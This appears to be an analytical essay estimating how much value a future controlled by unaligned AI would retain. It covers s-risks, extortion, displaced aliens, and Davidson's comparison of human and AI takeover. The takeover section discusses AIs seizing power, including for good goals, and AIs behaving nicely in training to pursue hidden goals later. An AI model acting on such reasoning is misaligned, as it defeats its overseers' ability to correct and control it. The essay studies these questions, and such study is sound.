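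A second commenter argued that predicting what the aliens would do may be about as hard as alignment. A simulated civilization that hands over control to anybody is no better than a random one, so it must also check whether its successor would do the same, which makes the definition of "nice" circular. We also can't watch the aliens go through the process. A perfectly simulated civilization uses less computing power than the one simulating it, so control could pass only to ever smaller civilizations. We would have to predict the aliens' behavior from something less than a full simulation, with a poor understanding of their societies.

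Christiano thought this looked easier. The aliens would be no smarter than us, so we could run them, see whether they were building the same kind of project, and let them out with a probability equal to our confidence that they would carry it through. Where a real result would take too much computation, we could show them a made-up one, since simulating a person who thinks they have seen a result takes much less computation than producing it. We could also rerun them under many conditions and recruit some of them to explain how their society makes decisions. The commenter answered that before handing over control, the aliens would be running large simulations of their own, mixed in with their ordinary thinking. We wouldn't have enough computation to reproduce all of that, so we would still be guessing what they would do. Christiano agreed that some guessing was necessary. The argument that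 the plan protects nice civilizations depends on whether anyone could build the required test, which the dispute leaves open.

Christiano still favors working on alignment. Even if we knew how to build an unaligned AI that was probably a good successor, he would strongly prefer an aligned one, because it would give us more time to think before making an irreversible decision. Choosing a good successor is his "Plan B" in case alignment proves too difficult. He is also "a bit scared" of the topic, because it seems to let people hope for the best without real justification.

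### How much he thinks we would lose

Christiano's remarks about the size of the loss vary. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he guessed that an AI left to do its own thing would be "half as good" as humans doing theirs. That would make this outcome half as bad as extinction and half as important to prevent, but he didn't think a factor of two would be decisive. He may have picked a half only to illustrate the point. Later in the interview, he warned that his opinions on the subject were "40% views", not 80% ones.

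Christiano made a similar point to a reader of the post who thought a universe of paperclips wouldn't be so bad. Christiano agreed that it would be better than extinction, but said that if it were halfway between extinction and flourishing, preventing it would be nearly as important as preventing extinction.

In 2021, he told Daniel Filan, host of the AI safety podcast AXRP, that failure to align AI makes the future perhaps 10% or 20% worse in expectation, a figure that already allows for the chance that alignment succeeds. If we definitely "mess up alignment maximally", he expected to lose close to 100% of humanity's potential, though he thought the result probably wouldn't be quite as bad as a barren Earth. This implies a retained fraction just above zero, but only for the worst failures. He also described the result of misalignment as a compromise between human flourishing and whatever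 the AIs want, which could be basically all paperclips if the AIs were much more competent than us. A milder failure that left humans a larger share would retain more, so his 2018 average of 25% could be consistent with the later remark. He may also have become more pessimistic.

The estimate of 10% or 20% can't settle which is right, because it combines the chance of failure with the amount lost. If failure loses everything, the chance of failure is 10–20%. To produce the same expected loss, the chance must be about 13–27% if the AI future retains a quarter of the value, and 20–40% if it retains half. These figures assume that the human future would fulfill humanity's whole potential. Christiano doesn't believe it would, since he told Filan that misalignment accounts for only a minority of the ways we fall short. If an aligned future fulfilled only half of the potential and an unaligned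 one none of it, the chance of failure would again be 20–40%.

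## Estimates below zero

A future controlled by unaligned AI could have negative value for several independent reasons. It might contain more suffering than happiness. The AI might harm civilizations that it will never meet. Or it might take galaxies that somebody else would have used better, which makes the value negative only if zero is defined as the value of a universe without us.

The plainest judgment that the expected value is negative appears in the discussion under Neyman's question. After Greenblatt gave his estimates, another participant, apparently Wei Dai, asked why Greenblatt thought the value was positive. Dai was very uncertain, but his best guess was that a misaligned AI controlling the universe would have negative expected value, partly because he gives some weight to suffering-focused ethics. He didn't say how far below zero.

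Dai added that Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, had raised the possibility in 2018. Dai apparently meant a comment under Christiano's post about good successors, in which Kokotajlo warned that a paperclip maximizer could turn out much worse than human extinction in a nuclear war. Kokotajlo wrote that this depends on how acausal trade works and on "suffering subroutines", which are programs inside a larger system that can themselves suffer.

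### Suffering among an AI's workers

An s-risk is a risk of suffering on a cosmic scale. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* separates incidental s-risks, in which suffering is an unintended result of pursuing some large goal, from agential ones, in which powerful beings cause it on purpose. It also lists natural s-risks, which arise without anyone's intervention. An indifferent AI with suffering workers would be an incidental s-risk.

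Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, argue that s-risks are comparable to extinction risks in both severity and probability. Their claim covers s-risks from every source, and they think superintelligence could prevent s-risks as well as cause them, so the claim isn't an estimate of the average value of a future controlled by unaligned AI. But their account of how such an AI might cause suffering is the most detailed in this debate.

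Sotala and Gloor start with animals. A committee of the US National Research Council concluded that we should regard at least all vertebrates as capable of feeling pain. Pain guides behavior, and because it evolved, it may be the simplest way to do so. A superintelligence would need subagents, such as worker robots or programs that do its thinking, and it might build them to feel pain if that were the most efficient way to make them useful. Humans evolved empathy for reasons that might not apply to a single AI with no rivals and nothing to gain from caring about others. The AI could therefore create vast numbers of workers that sometimes suffer, and Sotala and Gloor think the total suffering could be far higher than in an advanced human civilization, where people would want to help.

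The step from evolution to engineering is the weakest part of this argument. Evolution can't give an animal instructions, so the animal needs an internal signal that makes it avoid injury. A superintelligence could write a worker's goals directly, or copy a worker that already does the job well. Pain might survive as an efficient method of control, but it might also be a distraction that a good designer removes. The alignment researcher who argued with Barnett suspected that AIs trained from outside might not need to feel pleasure or pain, which is as much a reason to doubt that the workers would be miserable as to doubt that they would be happy.

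According to Sotala and Gloor, the amount of suffering an unaligned AI would cause depends heavily on what suffering requires. If very simple algorithms can suffer, an AI that makes no effort to avoid suffering is more likely to run large numbers of them by accident. If suffering requires something specific, such as a particular kind of self-model (a system's representation of itself), it may be rare. They also mention that an AI needn't be unaligned to cause suffering, since its makers might program it to care only about humans or minds sufficiently like ours, and it would then be indifferent to whatever its subroutines felt. An aligned future could therefore contain the same suffering if the humans directing it didn't think to look for it.

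In reply to Dai, Greenblatt says he thinks a unit of computation that causes suffering by accident is far less bad than the best use of that unit is good. Suppose the best use of all resources is worth 1, and an AI spends 1% of its resources on suffering workers. Suppose also that a unit spent on them is a hundredth as bad as the best use is good. With these invented figures, the workers lower the value of the future by 0.0001. Even if the AI spent everything on them, they would lower it by only 0.01, less than a tenth of the value of one ninth that Greenblatt assigns to AI control.

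This reply supports the claim that the total can't be far below zero much better than the claim that it isn't below zero at all. If an AI's own goals produce nothing of value, as Soares thinks is nearly always true and Greenblatt thinks is usually true, no happiness would offset the workers' suffering, and the total would be slightly negative even for someone who weighs happiness and suffering equally. For most purposes, −0.0001 is the same as zero, though a strict utilitarian might still prefer an empty universe.

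The weight someone gives to suffering matters more when the future contains both happiness and suffering. A commenter in a separate discussion of s-risks proposed that one should support work to reduce extinction risk if one expects the future to contain more happiness per unit of suffering than one would demand in return for it. If the future will hold 20 units of happiness for each unit of suffering, a person who demands ten should want it to happen and a person who demands a hundred should not. The commenter admitted that this test leaves out cooperation with other people, moral uncertainty, and how much good extra work could do. A future run by an indifferent AI would do worse on the test because the AI has no reason to create happiness.

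One of the s-risk paper's two authors wrote under Christiano's post that they have "pretty suffering-focused ethics", though they also care about other things, and would be happy with an unaligned AI as long as it didn't create lots more suffering. On this view, a universe of lifeless paperclips is acceptable, and the main worry is that the AI might create workers that suffer.

### A small chance of a terrible outcome

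Most of the disagreement about the average concerns rare outcomes much worse than workers suffering. An AI might run minds designed to be as miserable as possible, because it wanted their misery or because it was carrying out a threat. How much such outcomes lower the average depends on how likely they are and how much harm can be done with a unit of resources.

Greenblatt currently guesses that the best and worst possible uses of resources are relatively balanced, with the worst perhaps five times as bad per unit of computation as the best is good. Dai gives some weight to the possibility that they are far from balanced, which pushes him further toward a negative estimate.

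Suppose there is a 98% chance that the AI's future is mildly good, worth 0.1 on a scale where the best possible future is worth 1, and a 2% chance that the AI uses everything in the worst possible way. If the worst future is five times as bad as the best is good, the average is 0.98 × 0.1 − 0.02 × 5 = −0.002. The next table shows how the average changes with the two numbers that Greenblatt and Dai disagree about. The last column could describe someone who counts suffering ten times as heavily as Greenblatt does.

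| Chance of the worst outcome | Worst as bad as best is good | Five times as bad | Fifty times as bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.09 | 0.07 | −0.15 |
| 1% | 0.09 | 0.05 | −0.40 |
| 2% | 0.08 | −0.002 | −0.90 |

In the last column, even a 0.5% chance makes the average clearly negative. Nobody can tell a 0.5% chance from a 0.05% chance by intuition, so a person with strongly suffering-focused views has no stable estimate of the average, even if they are confident about what usually happens.

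Soares's figures have the same weakness, although he isn't especially focused on suffering. He gives either kind of dystopia under misaligned AI a probability above zero but below 0.5%. If the worst outcome had a 0.4% chance and were five times as bad as the best outcome is good, it would lower the average by 0.02. The good outcomes in his table can add only about 0.01, so his rounded odds are compatible with a slightly negative average.

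Greenblatt thinks an AI's own goals are very unlikely to lead to the worst outcome, and he sees no strong story in which an AI wants something extremely bad. This seems right for AIs whose goals have nothing to do with minds. An AI that wants a certain molecular pattern has no more reason to make creatures miserable than to make them happy. The stories in which someone deliberately uses resources in the worst way involve either an AI whose goals refer to people but are badly wrong in some way, or a conflict in which one side's suffering is useful to the other.

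### Harm to civilizations elsewhere

Dai's other argument is about conflict with agents that the AI could never reach. He argued that, because our universe is small, most of the good or harm we could do is in the rest of the multiverse, meaning any other universes that may exist. An aligned civilization would likely influence them for the better, and an unaligned AI would probably influence them for the worse. If so, the harm elsewhere could outweigh anything valuable the AI did here, including anything it did for us in an acausal trade.

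An unaligned AI could do harm by exploiting AIs that distant agents can manipulate. An AI in another universe might be able to work out what agents elsewhere would demand of it, but not be wise enough to ignore them. If it concluded that some agent had committed to punishing disobedience, it might obey without ever receiving a message. Dai worries that an unaligned AI would compete with us, and with others whose values are better by our standards, to manipulate such AIs. A vulnerable AI that could have served good purposes might instead make paperclips in its own universe.

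This harm counts even when zero is defined as the value of a universe that nobody ever uses. If our universe were empty, the better civilizations would have one fewer competitor, and more of the vulnerable AIs would presumably end up under their influence. In that respect, the argument applies even if the AI isn't cruel, as long as it is effective at getting what it wants and indifferent to everything else.

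Greenblatt calls the concern reasonable but thinks it implausible that much of the value, from our perspective, comes from extorting other civilizations. He guesses that extortion claims at most 5% of usable resources and that trade adds about 10%, so he concludes that competition over who extorts whom matters less than trade. He adds that the two percentages are comparable only if our universe isn't much better suited to one than to the other.

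The comparison also depends on what happens to the extorted resources. If the victims give in, 5% of the resources go to paperclips and the loss is about 0.05. If the victims refuse and the threats are carried out in the worst possible way, each unit loses its good use and gains one five times as bad as the lost use was good, so the loss is 0.05 × 6 = 0.30. That is more than 0.21, the value of the AI's future with trade included on Greenblatt's figures, and it would bring the total to −0.09 if the AI were responsible for all of the loss. If only a tenth of the extorted resources went to carrying out threats and the rest went to paperclips, the loss would be 0.075 and the total would stay positive. Greenblatt's point that carrying out a threat wastes resources is therefore the most important part of his reply, because without it his 5% limit wouldn't be enough to keep the total above zero.

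Dai gives little argument for his premise that an unaligned AI's influence would probably be bad. An unaligned AI that trades honestly gives its partners what they want, and some of those partners may want what we want. Its influence would be negative overall only if its manipulation and threats did more harm than these trades did good. Neither Dai nor Greenblatt has a model of how agents in different universes would deal with one another, so both are guessing.

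Others find the subject hard to take seriously. In one discussion of s-risks, a commenter thought the most important danger was that an AI in another universe might blackmail ours into torturing everyone, and another asked whether the first understood "how lunatic that sounds". A less dismissive reason for doubt is that torturing people is useful as a threat only if someone cares about them. A paperclip maximizer would respond to a threat to its paperclips but not to a threat to torture people. The agents most exposed to that kind of blackmail are those who care about suffering, including an aligned civilization from Earth.

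### Displaced aliens

An AI that causes no suffering can still be worse than nothing if it takes resources that others would have used well. One reader of Christiano's 2018 post argued that if valuable alien life could probably exist in the region we might reach, an expansionist AI of no moral value would be "much worse than blowing ourselves up with nukes". Similarly, a participant in the discussion *Worse than an unaligned AGI* was inclined to prefer the chance that decent aliens would arise and colonize the galaxy, without losing control to an AI of their own, to a paperclip-making AI that carried humanity's memories across the universe. Another participant thought this questionable at best.

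Greenblatt ranks the outcomes in the same order, although he thinks the AI's future is much better than leaving the resources unused forever. He values the AI's future at 0.21. If nobody else exists, the alternative is worth zero. If aliens may exist, its value is the share of the resources they would use multiplied by how well they would use them. AI control is worse whenever that product is above 0.21.

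Greenblatt's ranking therefore holds only if aliens are fairly common. Even if they used resources as well as he would, which he scores at 1, they would have to take more than 21% of ours on average. If they took only 10%, an AI worth 0.21 would be better than an Earth without any civilization, however good the aliens are.

The aliens could also lose control of their own AI. In a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, one participant asked whether releasing a misaligned AI was much the same as letting other civilizations take over. Another replied that we should think of humanity and the aliens as random samples from all the civilizations capable of spreading through space, each with some chance of aligning its AI with good values. If Earth's AI is misaligned, humanity has already failed to do this, while the aliens might succeed.

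This chance of failure makes the condition harder to meet. Suppose that aliens would take half of our resources, that half of alien civilizations keep control of their AI, and that a misaligned alien AI is worth the same 0.21 as ours. For Greenblatt's ranking to hold, the aliens who keep control must then be worth more than 0.63, since 0.5 × (0.5 × 0.63 + 0.5 × 0.21) = 0.21. Humans score 0.77 on the same scale, also with trade included. He would have to believe that successful aliens are almost as good as humans by his standards, or that aliens would take more than half of the resources. Neither belief is absurd, but he calls the ranking only probable.

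Soares reaches the same ranking for a different reason. He thinks aliens or their AIs would probably overrun a humanity without superintelligence, and he ranks random aliens above misaligned AI. If a universe without us counts as zero, his views therefore imply that the average value of AI control is probably negative, even if control by either aliens or AI would achieve only a very small part of the value he thinks possible.

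These comparisons affect how much worse a takeover is than other catastrophes. Suppose again that an Earth without a civilization is worth 0.25 because of aliens. An asteroid that killed everyone would reduce the value of the future from 0.77 to 0.25, a loss of 0.52, and an AI takeover would reduce it to 0.21, a loss of 0.56. The difference is small for Greenblatt, but for someone who gives the AI's future no value and accepts the other figures, a takeover would mean a loss of 0.77, about one and a half times the loss from the asteroid. People who worry about displaced aliens should therefore put more effort into preventing a takeover than into preventing an equally likely extinction, unless they also expect the AI's future to have substantial value.

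### AI that is almost aligned

Some people who worry about suffering fear a nearly aligned AI more than a completely indifferent one. An indifferent AI has no particular use for human minds, but an AI whose goals refer to people and leave out or reverse something important may keep people in existence and make their lives terrible. A participant in *Worse than an unaligned AGI* remarked that an AI keeping humans alive to torture them would be a sign that we had come closer to aligning it than not.

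For example, the 2018 comment that Dai seems to have had in mind predicts that an AI dedicated to preserving the human species, and no other human value, would be much worse than extinction in a nuclear war. According to the comment, the AI's makers should at least have specified that the humans be healthy and happy, and even that wouldn't be nearly enough. The person the comment addressed imagined a milder result. They thought the most efficient way to preserve living humans would be to keep them unconscious in self-sustaining containers spread across the universe, because people who suffer might kill themselves, which would defeat the AI's purpose. They also said they might prefer trillions of humans in extreme suffering to extinction, though they weren't sure, and few people with suffering-focused views would share that preference.

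The possibility of a near miss can make attempting alignment worse than accepting an indifferent AI. Suppose that an attempt has a 60% chance of success, worth 1; a 38% chance of producing an indifferent AI, worth 0; and a 2% chance of a near miss, worth −5. The average is 0.5, so the attempt is much better. For someone who thinks the near miss is worth −50, the average is −0.4, and the indifferent AI is better. Reducing the chance of a near miss from 2% to 1% would raise that person's average to 0.1, so they might care more about how alignment fails than about how often it succeeds.

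An opposing argument is that full alignment is the best outcome for people who want less suffering. One commenter argued that an aligned AI would act on our concern about suffering beyond our own civilization, and might give some of its resources to aliens who eat their young if they agreed to eat fewer. An indifferent AI would have no such reason to intervene. Another participant replied that any practical method of alignment is indirect, so we can't know today what it will produce, and that terrible outcomes could still come about in other ways.

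jonleighton and david-veldran (2026), in *The Moral Blind Spot in AI Governance*, add a danger that has nothing to do with technical failure. They think that an AI faithfully aligned with the values society holds now could preserve our neglect of suffering, amplify it, and lock it in. If they are right, the aligned future that everyone else puts in the denominator may itself be less valuable than it looks, and on the most suffering-focused views it may be below zero as well.

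## How good the human-directed future would be

Every retained fraction divides the value of an AI-controlled future by the value of a human-directed one, so a low opinion of what humans would do with the universe raises the fraction just as a high opinion of AI does. Most authors so far have thought much harder about the AI than about the humans. MacAskill is the main exception, and he is pessimistic about what humans would do.

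In his earlier book *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill thought that if humanity survives, the expected value of the future is less than 1% of what it might be. Some of the arguments in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, which he wrote with Moorhouse, moved him close to 10%, and closer analysis then lowered his estimate to 5–10%. These figures are his judgment of an average over many possible futures, not the output of a model, and they exclude futures in which a misaligned AI takes over. In a forum reply under the name wdmacaskill, he writes that he expects us to ruin the future even if alignment goes fine.

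The table shows what happens to the retained fraction if the AI future has a fixed value and the human future gets worse.

| AI future, as a share of the best feasible one | Human future worth 100% | Worth 10% | Worth 5% | Worth 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.1 |
| 1% | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1 |
| 5% | 0.05 | 0.5 | 1 | 5 |

If an AI-controlled future would be worth 5% of the best feasible future, its value relative to a human-directed future depends on how good the human one would be. An ideal human future would be worth 20 times as much. MacAskill's range puts the human future at 5% to 10% of the best feasible one, so the AI future would be worth between half as much and the same. His older estimate puts the human future below 1%, which would make the AI future more than five times as valuable.

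However, if the human-directed future is worth less, the AI-controlled one may be worth less too. If humans would do badly because the best uses of a galaxy are rare and hard to find, an AI would probably miss them too, and both values would fall. If humans would do badly because they are selfish or quarrelsome, a future controlled by an AI without those faults could still be worth 5%.

MacAskill uses his estimate of the human-directed future mainly to argue about priorities. In an illustration with numbers he calls close to his views, there is a 20% risk of a catastrophe that leaves the future worth nothing, and a surviving future achieves 10% of the best feasible value. Removing the risk would gain 2% of the best feasible value, while making every surviving future ideal would gain 72%, or 36 times as much. Raising the surviving future from 10% to 12.5% would be as good as removing the risk.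 If all of the risk came from AI takeover and the AI future were worth 5% instead of nothing, raising the surviving future from 10% to 11.25% would be enough. MacAskill suspects that improving the future is harder to work on than preventing catastrophe, so he claims only that the two have roughly similar priority.

In *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, Moorhouse warns that a future with a tiny score need not be barren. Our world with all harm and pain removed might achieve only a tiny fraction of what a great future could, but its joy and discovery would still be real. Likewise, a low score for an AI future could describe a lifeless universe or a pleasant but small civilization.

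### Would people come to agree on what is good?

Humans could reach a very good future if most people with power came to hold the correct moral view and wanted to act on it. MacAskill and Moorhouse call this widespread, accurate and motivational convergence. It requires people to want to do whatever is best and to change course if they learn they were wrong. If such convergence were likely, it would hardly matter who was in charge, because even a global dictator would probably work out what makes the future valuable and pursue it. A surprising number of people who read drafts of their essay believed this.

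MacAskill and Moorhouse don't expect today's agreement about what is good to last. People now agree on the value of health, wealth and freedom, but these are useful for almost any purpose. Someone who wants bliss and someone who wants satisfied preferences both need a healthy body. With enough technology, though, the person who wants bliss might become a mind in undifferentiated bliss with hardly any preferences left. The essay compares moral reflection to walking. Two people who leave the same spot in different directions are still close together after ten metres, but not after a hundred miles.

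Past moral progress doesn't reassure them much either. History shaped our values, so it's no surprise that we approve of the result. Many of the gains also came from people who could protest on their own behalf, but chickens can't, and developers could design digital minds that never complain.

Superintelligent advisers would correct many factual errors, but people could still ask for advice that doesn't challenge their basic commitments, much as politicians now choose advisers who share their outlook. People might also dislike what their wiser selves would recommend and ignore it.

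Greenblatt is optimistic about human control partly because he expects rich people's selfish wants to use few galaxies. MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that very rich people will turn to whichever wants are slowest to run out, but those wants needn't be altruistic. Someone might collect galaxies just to have them, or want ever more shrines to themselves. Billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would yield $800 billion a year at a 5% return, and they give away about $50 billion a year, or about 6% of that return. Greenblatt takes the giving of the very rich as an encouraging sign, but these figures make that sign look weaker. Annual giving may understate their generosity, because some will leave fortunes to charity when they die.

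The two authors also make a more general argument that applies whether or not morality is objective. If it is, the correct view would probably strike most people as very strange, so they might learn it and not act on it, or avoid learning it. If it isn't, nothing makes people who start from different views and reflect in different ways reach the same conclusions. Even two classical utilitarians would have to agree on which experiences are best and which physical structures produce them most efficiently. There may be a vast range of possible experiences that no human has had, and shared human preferences are little help in choosing among them.

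### Bargains between people who disagree

MacAskill and Moorhouse think trade is a more likely route to a very good future. Suppose most people want a happy, recognizably human civilization, and a small group of total utilitarians wants as many good lives as possible. The majority could take the Milky Way and leave every other reachable galaxy to the utilitarians. Each side would then get nearly everything it wants.

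The bargain works because the majority is easy to satisfy. Two groups that both want as much as possible of different things have much less to offer each other. If people with the correct view also want as much as possible, their share of resources therefore matters a great deal. MacAskill and Moorhouse guess that if one person in N has altruistic preferences, such people will make up about 10 in N of those whose wants grow in proportion to resources.

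By that guess, if one person in a hundred were an altruist, altruists would be a tenth of the people competing for distant galaxies. With equal shares, they would get a tenth of those galaxies, and less than that would go to the correct view unless all the altruists held it. The essay doesn't derive its 5–10% estimate this way, but the result is close. For altruists to get half of the galaxies, as Greenblatt expects, one person in twenty would have to be an altruist, and the altruists would still need to agree on what is good.

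People who can bargain can also threaten one another. Someone who cares nothing for animals could threaten to mistreat large numbers of them unless an animal lover hands over resources. The authors think that threats that are carried out could destroy most of the human future's value, or even make it worse than extinction, if bad things count for more than good ones, but they haven't studied the problem closely. A future under a single AI would have no rival powers inside it, so it would lose the gains from trade but also avoid internal threats, although distant civilizations could still threaten it.

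Cooperation can also help when everyone cares a little about the same moral aim. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* uses the term "moral public good" for something that many people want to exist for moral reasons, such as an end to factory farming. Suppose a million people own one galaxy each. Each values a galaxy spent on themselves at 1, and a galaxy that anyone spends on the shared cause at 0.00001. Acting alone, each person spends their galaxy on themselves. If they all agree to give, each gets 1,000,000 × 0.00001 = 10, which is ten times better by their own standards. A single ruler with the same preferences who owned all million galaxies would keep every one, since there would be nobody else to contribute, and so would a selfish AI in sole control.

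Some readers thought even 5–10% might be too high. Forethought's summary of *No Easy Eutopia* treats value as a product of many factors, so one serious mistake can remove most of it. The forum post *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* replies that with hundreds of factors, the average future might have only 10⁻²⁰ of the value of a near-best one. If humans scored 0.8 on every factor, ten factors would leave 11% of the value, and two hundred would leave a fraction of about 4 × 10⁻²⁰. The post also objects that the model can't produce a future worse than nothing, because every factor lies between zero and one.

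The number of factors matters even more for the comparison with AI. If an AI scored 0.7 on every factor where humans scored 0.8, its future would be worth about a quarter as much as the human one with ten factors, and less than a hundred-billionth as much with two hundred. With two hundred factors, a small advantage in each makes human control overwhelmingly better, even though both futures are almost worthless compared with the ideal.

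One participant in the discussion thread said they were about as pessimistic as MacAskill but were reluctant to give a number because they were very unsure how to quantify it. They wanted to pause AI development now, partly to gain time for improving the human future, for example by finding ways to make AIs better at philosophy. Moorhouse tentatively preferred a pause in two years to one now, because more capable AI could help with such problems. He thought the later pause might plausibly be ten times as useful for solving them.

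### Whether AIs would converge too

The retained fraction also depends on who else would converge. MacAskill and Moorhouse consider three possibilities, all under good conditions. In the first, almost nobody with different preferences converges. In the second, humans mostly converge with one another, but aliens and AIs don't. In the third, a fairly large share of humans, aliens and AIs all converge. They find the second less plausible than the other two, although many people believe it and it is the natural reason to expect humans to do well and AIs badly. If the target is very narrow, human preferences are too vague to bring everyone to it, so any convergence would have to come from something other minds could also recognize, such as better arguments or the nature of good experiences.

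An example with invented numbers shows how much the retained fraction can depend on whether AIs converge when humans do. Suppose the human future is worth 10% of the best feasible one if humans converge, the AI future is worth 5% if AIs converge, and each is worth nothing otherwise. If there is a 45% chance that both converge, a 10% chance that only humans do, and a 45% chance that neither does, the human future averages 5.5% and the AI future 2.25%, so the retained fraction is 0.41. If there is instead a 10% chance that both converge and a 45% chance that only humans do, the human average is still 5.5%, but the AI average falls to 0.5% and the fraction to 0.09.

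MacAskill still counts misaligned takeover as a future of roughly zero value. This is hard to reconcile with his sympathy for the third possibility, unless an AI that seizes power is unlikely to reflect under good conditions. But he told 80,000 Hours in an interview that the character developers give an AI can affect how good the world would be if that AI took over, because a misaligned AI could have a wide range of goals, some better than others.

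### One human ruler against one AI

MacAskill and Moorhouse also name concentrated power as an obstacle to a very good future, because a small group is less likely to include anyone with the correct moral view. A person could use obedient AI to take over the world, and that future would count as aligned in the sense that the AI did what a human wanted. In the Forethought research note *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, Davidson (2025) asks whether this would be worse than a takeover by AI itself.

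Davidson expects a future AI to live up to human moral standards better than a randomly chosen human would. Evolution rewarded our ancestors for selfishness whenever they could get away with it, and people still benefit from subtle selfishness. Developers, in contrast, work hard to reward models for being helpful, harmless and honest. They can also monitor a model's behavior, and even its reasoning, much more closely than society can monitor a person's. He describes the models of early 2025 as nice, open-minded and cooperative, with great values.

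Readers offered mixed evidence. A commenter on the first version of *Human takeover might be worse than AI takeover* cited an experiment in which GPT-3.5 cooperated in about 65% of prisoner's dilemma games, against 37% for humans. In another experiment, groups of agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet learned to cooperate, but groups running on GPT-4o betrayed one another. The commenter guessed that Claude was probably more altruistic than the median Western human, and that most other models were about as altruistic as that human or a bit less so. These are old models, and they had no money to lose, so the games are weak evidence about how an AI would act if it had a real chance to take over.

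Davidson also warns against assuming that future models will be like those of early 2025. Developers will probably train them much more on automated tasks, such as software engineering, that reward whatever gets the job done. This could produce drives like a strong wish to finish on time, which would be a poor guide to what to do with a galaxy. He thinks such AIs might waste large parts of the future but would still create a lot of value, because they would also have some training in kindness.

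### Adjusting for who seizes power

The comparison should be between the humans and the AIs that would take over, rather than between a random human and a random AI. Davidson first reasons that we know roughly how human values vary, whereas an AI's values might be anything from excellent to completely alien. If only those with bad values seize power, the AIs that do so could be worse than the humans who do, even if the average AI is better than the average human.

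As an invented example, suppose 85 in 100 AIs have good values and would make a future worth 0.5, while the other 15 would make one worth nothing. Suppose also that 70 in 100 humans would make a future worth 0.4, and the other 30 would make one worth 0.2. The table gives the average value of the futures that usurpers would create, depending on how much more likely the worse type of each is to seize power.

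| Worse type's likelihood of seizing power | AI usurpers | Human usurpers |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 0.43 | 0.34 |
| 4 times higher | 0.29 | 0.27 |
| 10 times higher | 0.18 | 0.24 |

Davidson then argues that the selection is probably weaker for AIs. Whether an AI takes over depends mostly on whether it accepts human correction and respects people's rights and the law, and only partly on its long-term goals. An AI with excellent goals might still seize power to achieve them. A takeover would therefore be strong evidence that developers had failed to make the AI cooperative, but only moderate evidence that its goals were bad.

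Davidson suspects that the selection among humans could be very strong, because people who seize the world are more likely to be narcissistic, manipulative or callous. In the table, that might mean comparing AI usurpers from the second row (0.29) with human usurpers from the third (0.24). Humans are also more likely than AIs to be sadistic or vengeful, which could make their rule much worse than a wasted universe. But Davidson notes that many bad people behave badly to gain something, and a ruler with unlimited wealth would have less to gain.

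He also thinks it is a "very big deal" that humans are less competent than AIs. A human ruler might blunder in handling threats or commitments to other powerful agents, whereas an AI able to conquer the world would probably be too smart to make such mistakes. He acknowledges that this advantage disappears if the ruler takes an AI's advice.

Overall, he is "leaning towards thinking AI takeover would be less bad than human takeover". He gives no probability or fraction of value retained, and Forethought labels the piece a rough note with less confidence than usual in its methods and conclusions. He ended the January 2025 version leaning toward preferring AI even given a takeover. In the May update he words this more cautiously, and he still writes that adjusting for who seizes power, taken alone, makes AI takeover look worse.

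### What the critics said

The most important objection came from a commenter under *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* whom others call Evan. He thought Davidson was right only if alignment turns out to be easy. AIs trained mostly on human text, with a little human feedback, might be easy enough to align. But he expected developers to rely much more on rewarding results, as OpenAI did with its o1 model, and he thought this would make AIs much harder to align. Davidson replied that this affects how likely a takeover is, and asked whether it also affects how bad one would be. Evan answered that it does.

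This is a serious problem for Davidson's argument because most takeovers would then happen in the worlds where they are worst. Suppose alignment is equally likely to be easy or hard, and an AI takes over in 2% of the easy worlds and 40% of the hard ones. About 95% of takeovers would happen in hard worlds. If a future controlled by the AI is worth 0.5 in an easy world and nothing in a hard one, its average value after a takeover would be only 0.024. If the chances of takeover were instead 10% and 20%, the average would be 0.17. Davidson's argument is therefore much stronger if alignment often fails to make AIs cooperative even when it is easy.

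Another reader agreed that training by results would make alignment harder, but not by enough to make Davidson wrong. The reader thought the training data would still shape an AI's values more than anything else, so developers could control the values by controlling the data. A critic replied that a smart enough AI would behave nicely in training whatever its goals were, to get a chance to act on them later. On this view, developers who reward kindness learn almost nothing about which goals they have produced.

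Davidson also doubts that AIs would want anything truly alien, since he thinks humans and AIs divide the world into much the same concepts. One commenter objected that AI systems often learn goals quite different from the intended ones. Another replied that this is mainly evidence about whether AIs will care about what we tell them to, whereas Davidson claimed that their goals will be easy to express in human concepts. The first commenter accepted this. Researchers can usually describe the mistaken goals of simple systems in human terms, such as identifying rulers instead of tumors, but the commenter expected this to become less true as systems become more complex.

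Several readers argued about whether a ruler would let humanity go extinct. Few people want that, and one reader thought a ruler would keep some people alive because most of what people want beyond physical comfort involves other people. Another replied that past conquerors all needed human helpers, but a ruler with advanced AI could replace everyone with more agreeable artificial companions.

What a ruler would do with distant galaxies matters much more to the retained fraction. The best defense of human rule came from a reader who argued that power-hungry people can have terrible plans for their surroundings but rarely have strong preferences about other galaxies, so most of the universe could be pretty good even if the places a dictator sees might be bad. Someone objected that a consistent power-seeker would send out probes to hoard all reachable matter and prolong their own life, rather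 than leave it to free people. The defense works only if the ruler is indifferent to distant galaxies and also lets other people use them, because indifference alone could leave them empty.

One reader who had discussed the question at the Center on Long-Term Risk recalled various people concluding that human takeover is probably better in expectation than AI takeover. This reader thought Davidson's own arguments supported that conclusion, with significant uncertainty. Another reader expected human and AI takeover to have much the same range of outcomes, largely because they had a low opinion of the average person's values.

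### Where a human ruler ranks

MacAskill thinks a human power grab would make the future worse if humanity survives, while misaligned AI takeover would lose nearly all of its value. He therefore ranks broad human control first, one human ruler second and AI takeover last, although he gives no figure for the ruler. Davidson leans toward ranking AI takeover above one human ruler. He doesn't rank broad human control explicitly, but he presumably puts it first too, since he worries about both kinds of takeover. Greenblatt's figures put humans in general well above AI and don't cover a single ruler. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* gives the possibility that the future might still be all right under concentrated power as one of the main arguments against working on the problem.

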